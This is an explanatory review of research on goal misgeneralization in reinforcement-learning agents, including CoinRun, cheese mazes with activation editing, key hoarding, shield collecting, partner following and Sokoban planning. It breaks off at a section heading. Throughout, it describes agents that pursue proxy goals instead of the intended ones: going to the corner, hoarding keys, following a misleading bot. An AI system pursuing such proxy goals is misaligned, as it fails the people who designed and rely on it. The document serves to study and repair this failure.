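For a recurrent agent, speed control would again be possible, since the agent can compare successive frames. The best test would be to push the agent in the direction it is already going. Suppose pressing right moves the character one cell per step and a steady wind adds half a cell. An agent that moves right by default would now cover 1.5 cells per step, while an agent that controls its speed at one cell per step would press right only half the time. A headwind of the same strength would not distinguish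 them, because both would press right all the time and slow to half a cell per step.

The agent may be more likely to control its distance from enemies than any variable related to moving right. The enemies' pacing already disturbs this distance in every episode. In one of the levels Armstrong and colleagues show, the standard agent stays on the left, away from the enemies, so avoiding them can override moving right. An experimenter could move an enemy towards the waiting agent and see whether the agent backs away to the same distance.

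No one appears to have published a study that moves the CoinRun agent back or blocks its way during an episode. In the closest experiment, from *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an ordinary CoinRun agent hand individual steps over to an "expert" agent they had trained on levels with randomly placed coins. The expert could move the character somewhere the ordinary agent would not have gone, then return control. The researchers measured whether the character got the coin, but did not report whether the ordinary agent undid the expert's moves.

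### Attempts to repair the failure

Trinh and colleagues studied when an agent should ask for help. In one set of methods, the ordinary agent asked when its action probabilities indicated uncertainty. Over 1,000 levels, it collected more coins this way than when it never asked. But it mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking when uncertain.

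The timing fits an agent that moves right by default. At the wall, moving right no longer achieves anything, and in training the episode would already have ended.

The researchers then trained two more policies to decide when to call the expert, this time on the test levels. The first took the screen as input and called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second took only the features from the second-to-last layer of the ordinary agent's network. It called the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and it tended to do so near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the ordinary agent's features do not capture the coin. This could still be compatible with the coin detector in *Understanding RL Vision*, if earlier layers detect the coin and later ones discard the information.

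Armstrong and colleagues repaired their agent without giving it any reward from the new levels. Their method collected images from 50 levels with moved coins, compared them with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two candidate reward functions, roughly "get the coin" and "get to the right". A person could choose between them by picking one of two pictures. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

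The repaired agent took the coin in 71.70% of levels, against 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two functions, with no one choosing between them, took it in 65.42%. In the level where the standard agent had kept jumping against the wall, the repaired agent turned round and went back for the coin. One would expect this from an agent that controls its distance from the coin, although nobody moved the coin during the run. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper doesn't compare it with an agent trained directly on randomly placed coins, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure remains.

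A simpler repair is to place coins at random in the training levels, as Koch and colleagues did. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why this might not be enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of training levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. An agent that pursues the proxy then loses at most α in average return. If α is no larger than ε, and training can stop at any policy within ε of the best possible average return, it can stop at one that pursues the proxy.

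In CoinRun the loss is smaller than α because an agent that ignores the coin often hits it anyway. When 2% of levels have randomly placed coins and the blind baseline succeeds 55.5% of the time, the loss is about 0.02 × 0.445, or 0.009. A loss of less than 1% of the available reward was therefore enough to cut the failures to about a third. The theorem shows only that training can end with the wrong goal.

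Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret on levels where it misses the coin as a result, so training would concentrate on those levels even if they were rare at first. They prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of levels. Their method requires a reliable reward on the levels that reveal whether the agent pursues the coin. Armstrong and colleagues did not use one.

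The practical methods do not always find such a policy. In gridworld mazes with cheese usually in one corner, agents trained with these methods pursued the wrong goal less often than agents given standard training, but sometimes still did. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* also tested its repair in mazes, where it did not help if the cheese had always been in the same place during training.

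An agent may also keep traces of its first goal after further training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to seek one object and then another, and found that preferences from the first stage persisted after the second.

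## Maze agents when the cheese is moved

Researchers have worked out what one maze agent would do if an experimenter moved it to any other square in the middle of a run. This result is missing for CoinRun, which comes from the same collection of games. In the maze game, a mouse starts in the bottom left corner and looks for a piece of cheese, which earns a reward and ends the episode.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes with the cheese always in the top right corner. They then tested it on mazes where they placed the cheese at random before each episode. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

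Next, the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a square region in the top right of mazes measuring up to 25 by 25 cells, and widened that region from 1 by 1 to 16 by 16 cells. As the region grew, the agents found randomly placed cheese more often, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because location is an imperfect guide as soon as the region has more than one cell. For example, an agent trained on a 5 by 5 region can't rely on going to the corner, since the cheese is usually elsewhere in the region.

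*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the agent trained on the 5 by 5 region. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters everywhere in an image. The agent has no memory, and at each step it receives an image of the whole maze and moves up, down, left or right, or stays still.

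### A map of the policy's moves

A single run shows only what the agent does on the squares it visits. To see the rest, Mini and colleagues put the mouse on every free square of a maze in turn and recorded the network's action probabilities. They drew the result as a vector field, with one arrow per square. If π(a | s) is the probability of action *a* on square *s*, the arrow has the components

*x* = π(right | s) − π(left | s)

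*y* = π(up | s) − π(down | s).

Suppose the mouse would go right with probability 0.7, left with 0.1 and up with 0.2. The arrow is then (0.6, 0.2), which points mostly to the right. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the blog post that first reported their results, that an arrow of zero length has several possible meanings. The mouse might stand still, or it might be equally likely to go left and right.

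Because the policy is memoryless, the field also shows what the mouse would do if an experimenter moved it to any square during an episode. A second field, drawn with the cheese elsewhere, shows what the mouse would do from any square if the cheese were moved to that new position during an episode. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares, and different policies should produce quite different fields.

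| Policy | Where the arrows lead | Effect of moving the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Steers towards the cheese | To the cheese from every square | The arrows lead to the new place |
| Steers towards the corner | To the corner from every square | None |
| Repeats a memorized route | Along the route, with no consistent direction elsewhere | None on the route, unless the new view disrupts it |
| Does either, depending on the situation | To the cheese from some squares and to the corner from others | Some arrows switch from one destination to the other |

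The network fits the last row. In one maze that Mini and colleagues show, the arrows lead to the cheese from nearby squares and towards the top right from the others. Moving the mouse away from the cheese could therefore change where it goes, even though the cheese hasn't moved.

"The corner" is only a rough description of the other destination. In that maze the arrows stop short of the top right corner, and in another they lead towards the bottom right. Turner and colleagues at first dismissed such cases as exceptions, but later concluded that the agent's goals are richer than a combination of getting the cheese and going to the top right.

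### Where the two routes part

To find out what determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner, Mini and colleagues looked at mazes with a decision square, the square where the two routes separate. They ran the policy once in each of 10,000 random mazes, then discarded mazes that had no decision square or had the cheese in the top right 5 by 5 region, which left 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, which is therefore the accuracy of always predicting "cheese".

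Three features of the maze improved on that prediction:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The larger each distance was, the less likely the mouse was to go to the cheese. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing, removing a little over a third of the errors. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because the policy chooses its actions at random according to their probabilities and could act differently in the same maze.

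Of the three features, the distance between the cheese and the corner matters most. Removing it reduces accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. For example, in one maze from Turner and colleagues, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the top right, but in another it doesn't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the top right.

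The influence of the straight-line distance from the decision square is odder, because a mouse that cared only about reaching the cheese quickly would consider only the number of steps. This influence is also the least certain of the three, because the straight-line distance is closely related to the number of steps. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 networks trained with regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15. The other two features discouraged cheese-seeking in every network, but the straight-line distance did so in only nine.

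After a disturbance, the mouse controls its distance from the cheese in some situations and heads for somewhere in the top right in others. Moving the cheese can switch it from one to the other. An experimenter who moved the cheese only a little way from the corner might therefore conclude that the mouse seeks cheese, but moving it to the far side of the maze might suggest that the mouse seeks the corner.

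Mini and colleagues describe this behavior as pursuing several goals that depend on context. The regression also fits a single goal in which both places have value and the cheese has less value when it is far away.

### How training gets past the corner

A mixture of corner-seeking and cheese-seeking also appears partway through training in a simpler setting. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a memoryless agent in an open room of 11 by 11 cells. In the run they describe in most detail, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random position in the rest. They drew the policy with the same kind of arrows and found three stages:

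1. The mouse goes up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. The mouse heads for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it can.
3. The mouse goes straight to the cheese.

Suppose the mouse is in the middle of the room and the cheese is two cells above it. In the second stage, the mouse goes up and gets the cheese. If the experimenter moves the cheese two cells below the mouse, the mouse heads for the corner instead. In the first stage, moving the cheese would make no difference, and in the third, the mouse would turn round.

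Elliott and colleagues predicted from theory that training would pass from simple policies that do badly to complex ones that do well. Their measure of complexity rose sharply at each transition, as they expected. The 5 by 5 maze agent resembles the second stage, since it tends to take cheese near the corner and ignore cheese far from it. But Turner and colleagues say that too little training does not explain their agent's behavior, so it may not have been on its way to the third stage.

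Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how often the cheese's position must vary in training for agents to learn to go to the cheese. In their game Cheese in the Corner, a mouse searches a walled maze, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner. With standard training, which draws levels from a fixed mixture, agents went to the wrong place until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. Training that favored levels with high regret worked with 1%, and some versions worked with less.

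The simpler regret-based method stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them. A second method also makes small random changes to the stored levels between episodes. In the main experiments, these changes could not move the cheese out of the corner. When the researchers allowed this, the method could prevent the failure even if the original mixture had no levels with the cheese elsewhere.

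The methods depend on a good estimate of regret. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current return on a level from its highest return there so far. If the mouse has never found the cheese on that level, both returns are zero, so the mouse appears to have nothing left to learn there. The researchers also tried an ideal estimate, from a program that solves each maze. This estimate, combined with the method that changes levels, worked at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

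They also tested their agents on 122 versions of a single maze, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed but putting the cheese in a different position each time, and recorded the agent's return. Better training methods and more varied training levels increased the number of positions in which the agent succeeded. They placed the cheese before each run, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the cheese moved after the mouse had passed a fork.

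Their second game, Cheese on a Dish, uses a dish as the proxy instead of the corner. The cheese and the dish share a cell in most training levels but are in different cells in the test levels. Standard training needed the two to be apart in about 1% of levels, compared with 10% for the corner. An object may therefore be an easier proxy to unlearn than a place, although the games differ in other ways.

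### Editing what the network perceives

Moving the cheese changes the image the network receives. Mini and colleagues also kept the image fixed and changed the activations inside the network instead. About halfway through the network, these activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. In eleven of these channels, the high values appear where the cheese is and move when it moves.

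One of these is channel 55. The researchers picked a position in it where there was no cheese, set the number there to a high value, and kept it high throughout the run. This changed only one number out of 32,768, but the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze, as if the cheese were there.

The phantom cheese drew the mouse to some squares more reliably than to others. To measure this, the researchers removed the real cheese and calculated the probability that the mouse would walk directly to each square when they placed the phantom there. They converted this into an average probability per move so that long and short routes were comparable. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

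These numbers are less impressive than they look. A mouse that makes the right move with probability 0.647 at every step would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only about 1.3% of the time, though it could still arrive after a few wrong moves. The edits made the mouse more likely to reach even squares far from the route to the top right, but it was less likely to reach those than squares near the route. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than the phantom did, so the network must also track cheese in ways the eleven channels don't capture.

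In another experiment, the researchers ran the network on one maze, copied its values for the eleven channels, and inserted them while the network was processing a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, however different the walls are. Values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should redirect the mouse.

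Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the position of the cheese. The effect was much smaller when the researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over all squares of 30 mazes (1.26% with the cheese in a different place, 0.88% with it in the same place), perhaps because on many squares the way to either cheese is the same. In eleven other channels chosen at random, the position of the cheese made almost no difference (0.54% against 0.60%).

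The team could also make the cheese seem to disappear. They recorded the network's signals at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference, which they call the cheese vector, at every later step. In 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Random changes of similar size made the policy somewhat incoherent instead, so disruption alone does not explain the effect.

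Adding the cheese vector, in contrast, had almost no effect. One of the team suggested that subtracting the vector hides cheese at a particular place, while adding it gives the network information it already has. This would also explain why a cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. However, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese in some mazes but not in others.

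### A belief about the cheese or a wish for it

Turner and colleagues called channel 55 part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter on their post objected that the channel might instead encode a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief, whether or not it changes the agent's desire for cheese.

The team gave two replies. The first was that different channels seem to start different computations, each of which makes the mouse more likely to seek cheese under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, whereas editing channels 55 and 88 had similar, broader effects. The second was that a motivation is just the part of the network's computation that draws the agent towards a target, so changing where the agent takes the cheese to be is one way of changing its motivation.

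The commenter answered that editing beliefs would not reliably control a smarter agent, because such an agent could make complicated plans and it would be hard to predict what it would do with a new belief. The team member largely agreed, and said the work was mainly of interest for understanding how motivations are built.

The experiments fit the commenter's reading better. Holding a match under a thermostat's sensor switches off the heater and makes the room cold, but it doesn't change the reference level. Channel 55 resembles the sensor, since editing it changes where the mouse looks for cheese. If the edit made the mouse want cheese more, the mouse should also have gone to phantom cheese far from the top right, but it often ignored phantom cheese there, as it does real cheese.

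Researchers could test this by retraining the network with a penalty for touching the cheese, then checking whether channel 55 still tracks the cheese. If it does, and the mouse now avoids the phantom, the channel encodes the cheese's position and another part of the network determines whether the mouse approaches it.

### A yellow gem or a red line

Even when an agent clearly steers towards an object, we may not know which of the object's features it is using. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random position. In the test mazes they replaced it with a yellow gem and a red line, both placed before the episode began. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting those where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. It seemed to have learned to seek yellow things rather than lines.

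Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The game shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. If the objects disappear independently, an agent with no preference that goes to the only visible object, and picks at random when it sees both or neither, would choose the gem about 65% of the time. The flaw therefore probably exaggerated the preference for the gem but doesn't explain all of it.

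Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler game that avoids this problem, with 5 by 5 mazes that have no dead ends. They also found that an agent on its way to a yellow line accidentally crossed an invisible object about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of runs counts as a full preference for it.

Researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem.

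The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green one. Against a black background, its choices in the test then depend on the color of the line.

| Color grid the agent uses | Yellow gem or red line | Yellow gem or green line |
|---|---|---|
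| Red | Sees both, so may choose the line for its shape | Sees only the gem |
| Green | Sees only the gem | Sees both, so may choose the line for its shape |

If this is right, an agent that uses the green grid would seem to care about color in one test and about shape in the other. To check, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and let them choose between a green line and a red line. The agents split roughly evenly. Those that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, perhaps because it had also learned the shape.

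In another experiment, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. They trained more than 1,000 agents in all. Their results show why testing a single agent, as in many of the maze experiments above, can't reveal what a training method usually produces.

Brown and Young found the opposite tendency, with shape generally influencing agents' choices more than color. They trained memoryless agents on 8 by 8 mazes to reach objects of various shapes and colors, then placed two objects in each test maze before the episode began. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair for each agent. A cross was the most influential feature and black the least.

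The two studies used different networks and different colors. Brown and Young's red, green and blue objects each use one color grid, while the yellow objects in the earlier test use two. Neither study tried both sets of objects on the same network, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

Brown and Young also checked whether each agent's choices formed a consistent ranking. They gave every object a score and predicted that the agent would more often choose the higher-scoring object in a pair. The predictions were correct for almost 90% of pairs not used to calculate the scores. But the objects were in random positions, so each preference is an average over many distances. An agent that usually prefers crosses might still go to a nearby ring when the cross is far away, just as the cheese-seeking mouse gives up on distant cheese.

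## Agents that hoard keys and shields or follow a partner

The maze agents headed for objects and places, so an experimenter could test them by moving a piece of cheese. An agent may also pursue a quantity, such as the number of keys it holds, or a relation to another player, such as staying close behind it. To test for these, the experimenter might instead remove a key from the agent's inventory or send its partner the wrong way.

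### Keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on Keys and Chests, a maze game that Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019. The agent adds a key to its inventory by touching it. When it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent earns a reward, but it earns nothing for picking up a key.

The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key it collected. For the test, the researchers reversed the ratio before each episode began, which made half of the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, and it earned much less reward than in training.

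Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to seek keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned rewards. Adding a few levels with surplus keys to training might not have corrected this. The discount factor was the same as in CoinRun, so a chest opened 50 steps late keeps 95% of its value. A detour for useless keys therefore reduces the agent's return only slightly, unless the episode ends before the agent gets back to the chest.

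The game displays the agent's keys in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to collect these keys and left the remaining chests closed. An agent that heads for anything that looks like a key would make this mistake. Trying to collect the displayed keys would gain nothing for an agent that wanted to hold more keys, because it already has them. In training the agent could spend its keys as it went, so a pile of unused keys in the corner was probably rare.

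This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Like the CoinRun agent, this one can't remember earlier frames, so it can only tell how many keys it holds by looking at the display. It could treat the same pixels as a count in some situations and as a target in others. To tell these apart, an experimenter could draw three extra keys in the corner partway through an episode without giving the agent any. If the agent reads the display as a count, it should behave as if it had more keys and perhaps go straight to a chest. If it treats the drawn keys as a target, it should be more likely to head for the corner.

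Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game as a gridworld. Most of their training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. At most three chests can be opened in either case, so a lower score in the test levels isn't simply due to less available reward. Agents with standard training collected too many keys until the share of training levels with surplus keys reached about 10%.

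One of the regret-based methods, which had helped in the cheese mazes, did worse than standard training here. When there are few chests, an agent rarely opens all of them by luck, so its best return so far is often well below the best possible return. As a result, the method misses the levels that would have taught the agent most.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

An agent's own actions can also change its world during an episode. Monster Gridworld, by Shah and colleagues, is a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Each apple is worth one point. The monsters chase the agent, and when one catches it, the agent loses a point if it has no shield. If it has one, the monster and the shield disappear. The agent sees the whole grid and the number of shields it holds, up to ten. The best strategy is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, then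 apples.

The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on 100 or 200 steps, then ran all of them for 200 steps. They set the length before each episode and did not intervene during it. There are almost always monsters on the grid in the first 25 steps. Later, trained agents have often destroyed them all, and the agents trained on 25 steps had hardly ever experienced a grid without monsters.

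The 25-step agent kept collecting shields, and it collected fewer apples than the agent trained on 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, the 200-step agent picked up shields only about as often as an agent that moved at random. The 100-step agent behaved almost identically to the 200-step agent. The researchers trained ten agents for each length, dropped the best and the worst, and ran the other eight for 100 episodes each, so the difference isn't due to one unusual agent.

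The 25-step agent did not ignore apples altogether. Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals that fit its training, from always preferring shields to preferring them only while monsters are present, and its behavior fell between the two. It did not lack information about rewards, since it had earned points in training for eating apples and had never earned any for picking up a shield.

The agent caused the monsters to disappear, so their disappearance is not a disturbance in Powers's sense. It also happens at about the time the episode becomes longer than any the agent trained on. The network appears to be recurrent, so its internal state may by then be unlike those it had in training. Removing all the monsters at step 10 would separate the effect of episode length from a general preference for shields. If the agent then turned to apples, the problem would be the unusual length of the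 episode.

### A number to return to

Like "move right" in CoinRun, "as many shields as possible" gives the agent no value to return to. In the thermostat equations, the reference level *r* would be higher than any value *p* can reach, so the error *r* − *p* would never reach zero and the agent would collect shields at full speed whatever happened to its inventory.

Suppose an agent in a large maze picks up a key every ten steps and has six at step 60. The experimenter then takes three away. If the agent goes on collecting at the same pace, it will have seven keys at step 100 instead of ten. The disturbance has its full predicted effect, so by Runkel's rule the agent is not controlling the number of keys. An agent that keeps its count at six would have six keys at step 100 with or without the disturbance.

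Taking keys from an agent can give a misleading result if the experimenter puts them back in the maze. An agent that picks up every key it sees will find them again, so its total will recover as if it were controlling the number. Adding keys to the inventory avoids this problem. The table shows what three kinds of agent would do, assuming there are keys left to collect.

| Change during the episode | Keeps a fixed number of keys | Picks up every key it sees | Collects only the keys it can use |
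|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy three of its keys | Collects three more than it otherwise would | Carries on as before and stays three short | Replaces those it still needs |
| Give it three keys | Stops until it has spent the surplus | Carries on as before | Stops once it has a key for every closed chest |
| Remove three closed chests | Carries on up to its number | Carries on as before | Stops three keys earlier |

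The agent in the last column also controls a quantity, but its target depends on the number of closed chests, which is roughly what the designers wanted. The last row is needed to distinguish it from an agent with a fixed target.

Monster Gridworld contains some natural disturbances of this kind, because the agent loses a shield each time it collides with a monster. In one example run from Shah and colleagues, the agent loses its only shield to a monster and picks up another on the next step. An agent that grabs every shield within reach would have done the same, so we can't tell from this run whether the agent was restoring a variable.

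The limit of ten shields allows another test: an agent that controls the number of shields should stop seeking them once it has ten, while an agent that simply goes for shields should keep stepping on them. The agent can rarely have reached the limit in the 25-step episodes, so training probably did not teach it what to do there.

Neither research team changed the inventory during play, and apparently no one has published an experiment that did so with this kind of agent. For the memoryless agent in Keys and Chests, starting some levels with keys already in the inventory would answer the same question. If the agent in Monster Gridworld is recurrent, the experimenter would have to change the inventory mid-episode.

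Some quantities do have a level that is worth holding. In Tree Gridworld, also by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns a point for each tree it chops down on a grid that can hold ten trees. New trees appear faster when more are standing. With *n* trees left, the probability of a new one at each step is

0.3 × log(1 + *n*) / log(11),

which is about 26% with seven trees and 9% with one. With no trees, the researchers set it to one in a million. There are no separate episodes, and the agent keeps learning as it acts.

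At first the agent became so good at chopping that it cleared most of its grids and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop hardly more than an agent moving at random when a grid had six trees or fewer, and to chop eagerly when it had seven or more. After that, most grids had between six and nine trees.

This agent's behavior does have a value to return to. If an experimenter cut down four of eight trees, the agent should hold off chopping until new ones grew, and if the experimenter planted extra trees, it should chop them down. The researchers ran a similar test. They put the agent in grids that started with between one and ten trees and replaced each felled tree at once. They measured how eagerly it chopped at each number of trees, but did not check whether the number would recover after a disturbance in an ordinary run.

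### Following a partner that leads the wrong way

A moving partner disturbs the agent's distance from it at every step. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent trained at Google DeepMind to learn from such a partner. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and colored spheres, and has to visit the spheres repeatedly in a certain order. It gains a point for each correct sphere and loses one for each wrong sphere, but nothing in the world indicates the order.

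Both directions round the cycle count as correct, so a random guess at the order is right one time in three with four spheres and one time in twelve with five. The terrain, sphere positions and order change between episodes, so the agent can't rely on a path it memorized in training.

Part of the time during training, a scripted bot that knew the order was in the world with the agent. The agent earned nothing for following the bot, but the researchers also trained the network to predict the bot's position relative to the agent. In an ablation experiment, agents trained without this prediction task scored zero, as did agents without a recurrent layer.

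Shah and colleagues paired this agent with a misleading partner, a bot that always went to a wrong sphere next. When the bots were swapped before the episode began, the agent did far worse than a random policy across 100 worlds with five spheres. The agent's observation includes its latest reward, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

The bot's route was new in every world, so the agent must have been responding to the bot. It behaved like the car in Marken's demonstration that keeps its distance from the sports car. The run also shows that the agent was not working out the rewarded order for itself.

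It is less clear that the agent could have done what its designers wanted. When Bhoopchand and colleagues left it alone in a world, it failed to solve the task, so it may lack the skill to find the order by trial and error. In that case, its failure would not count as goal misgeneralization. A little further training could settle this, but Shah and colleagues don't report trying it. Still, the agent could have avoided most of the loss without exploring, because standing still would usually have given it a score of about zero.

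The agent may instead be pursuing the correct spheres but trusting its partner completely. The bot was almost perfect throughout training, so an agent that trusts its partner and one that just likes to follow would have learned the same behavior. The penalties are weak evidence against trust, because the agent had rarely been penalized while following a bot.

In the team's earlier report on the agent, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a partner bot took the correct route for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one in the same episode. The agent followed it, although it had just experienced the correct route and its rewards. This is a single plotted episode, but it suggests that the agent gives more weight to a visible partner than to what it remembers.

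An agent that follows the bot might be keeping close to it, or it might be visiting whichever spheres the bot visits. If the bot stopped halfway between two spheres, an agent keeping close would stop there too, while an agent copying the visits might go on to the next sphere by itself.

### When the partner leaves

To find out whether the agent remembers anything, Bhoopchand and colleagues made the bot vanish partway through the episode. The agent had already seen such changes in the most demanding form of training, where the bot disappeared and reappeared at random, staying present or absent for an average of between 45 and 900 steps.

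Their measure of cultural transmission compares three scores in the same task. Let *A*_full be the agent's score when the bot stays for the whole episode, *A*_half its score when the bot leaves halfway, and *A*_solo its score when the bot is never there. *E* is the bot's own score. The measure is

CT = ½ × (*A*_full − *A*_solo) / *E* + ½ × (*A*_half − *A*_solo) / *E*.

The table works it out for four imaginary agents.

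| Agent | *A*_full | *A*_half | *A*_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task without help | *E* | *E* | *E* | 0 |
| Follows perfectly, remembers nothing | *E* | 0.5*E* | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers perfectly | *E* | *E* | 0 | 1 |
| Follows and remembers imperfectly | 0.8*E* | 0.7*E* | 0 | 0.75 |

The second and fourth agents get the same score, although only one of them remembers anything. The first agent scores 0, as would an agent that learns nothing. The measure should therefore be used with other evidence.

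During training in a small empty world with four spheres, the measure rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow the bot, then towards 1 as it learned to carry on alone. The measure then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score continued to rise, because the agent had learned to find the order by experiment and no longer needed the bot. To keep later agents dependent on their partner, the researchers made the training worlds harder when the measure went above 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75.

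They tested the resulting agent with the recorded movements of a human player, in worlds outside its training range. It reached 0.85 in empty worlds with four spheres, and less with five. If the agent scores about zero alone and no better than its partner when following, 0.85 means that *A*_half was at least 0.7*E*. A pure follower could get at most 0.5*E*, so the agent must have remembered part of what it had seen.

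A longer test gives more direct evidence of the agent's memory. The partner was present for the first 900 steps, then stayed away for several more 900-step periods. The agent still scored well for several of those periods, even though its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. An agent trained with a partner that never left could not carry on through even the first period without one.

Bhoopchand and colleagues also borrowed a method from research on imitation in animals. Since both directions round the cycle earn the same reward, they had the bot demonstrate one of them and recorded which one the agent chose. An agent that ignored the demonstration would match it about half the time. This agent matched it in every completed cycle of all 1,000 trials, both while the bot was present and after it had left.

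The agent remembered bad demonstrations as faithfully as good ones. In one episode, the bot showed a wrong route for the first half and then vanished. The agent kept repeating the route by itself, entering wrong spheres along the way. Its distance from the partner can't explain this, because there was no longer a partner to follow. Removing the partner, like removing the goose's egg, leaves the agent no way to restore that distance, but the removal is useful here because it reveals what the agent has stored.

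The agent could also follow the bot under conditions that impaired its memory of the route. In games with six spheres, one more than in training, it followed perfectly even when the route crossed itself many times, but it no longer remembered the route reliably. When the researchers added random movements to the bot's behavior, the agent could learn and recall the route until the noise exceeded 30%, but it could still follow the bot at 50% noise.

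The agent probably doesn't store a list of movements. Its body has inertia and the ground may be bumpy, so small errors would add up if it replayed the same commands for thousands of steps. It must be correcting its course using what it senses. But it could be steering towards remembered places or remembered colors, and both fit the results. Bhoopchand and colleagues point this out and suggest moving the spheres when the partner leaves while keeping the order of colors the same, but they don't report doing so.

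Swapping two spheres might give a clearer answer than moving them to new places. After a move, an agent that remembers places would arrive at an empty spot and might start to search. Suppose the correct order is red, blue, green, yellow, and the experimenter swaps red and blue when the partner vanishes. An agent that remembers colors will keep visiting them in the same order and gain four points on every round. An agent that remembers places will visit blue, red, green, yellow. It is penalized for going from red to green and from yellow to blue, so it gains two points and loses two on every round.

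## A Sokoban agent when walls are added or removed during play

The agent that learned a route from its partner never faced a route that stopped working. Researchers have tested a similar situation in the puzzle game Sokoban. They added or removed walls during an episode, then read from the agent's network which way it was going to push the boxes.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and four targets on a floor of 8 by 8 squares.

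Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the agent's design, Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* and trained it by reward alone. The agent has no built-in model to predict the effect of a move and no built-in search procedure. It earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount at every step.

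The network is recurrent, and its internal state is laid out like the board. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. The layers run three times before each move, and the network carries the resulting state over to the next move.

Guez and colleagues trained this agent on 900,000 levels, and it solved 99% of test levels it had never seen, so it can't have succeeded by memorizing paths. On a harder set of levels, it solved about 5% more when they forced it to stand still for a few steps at the start, which suggested it was using the time to plan.

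### Reading the plan and changing it

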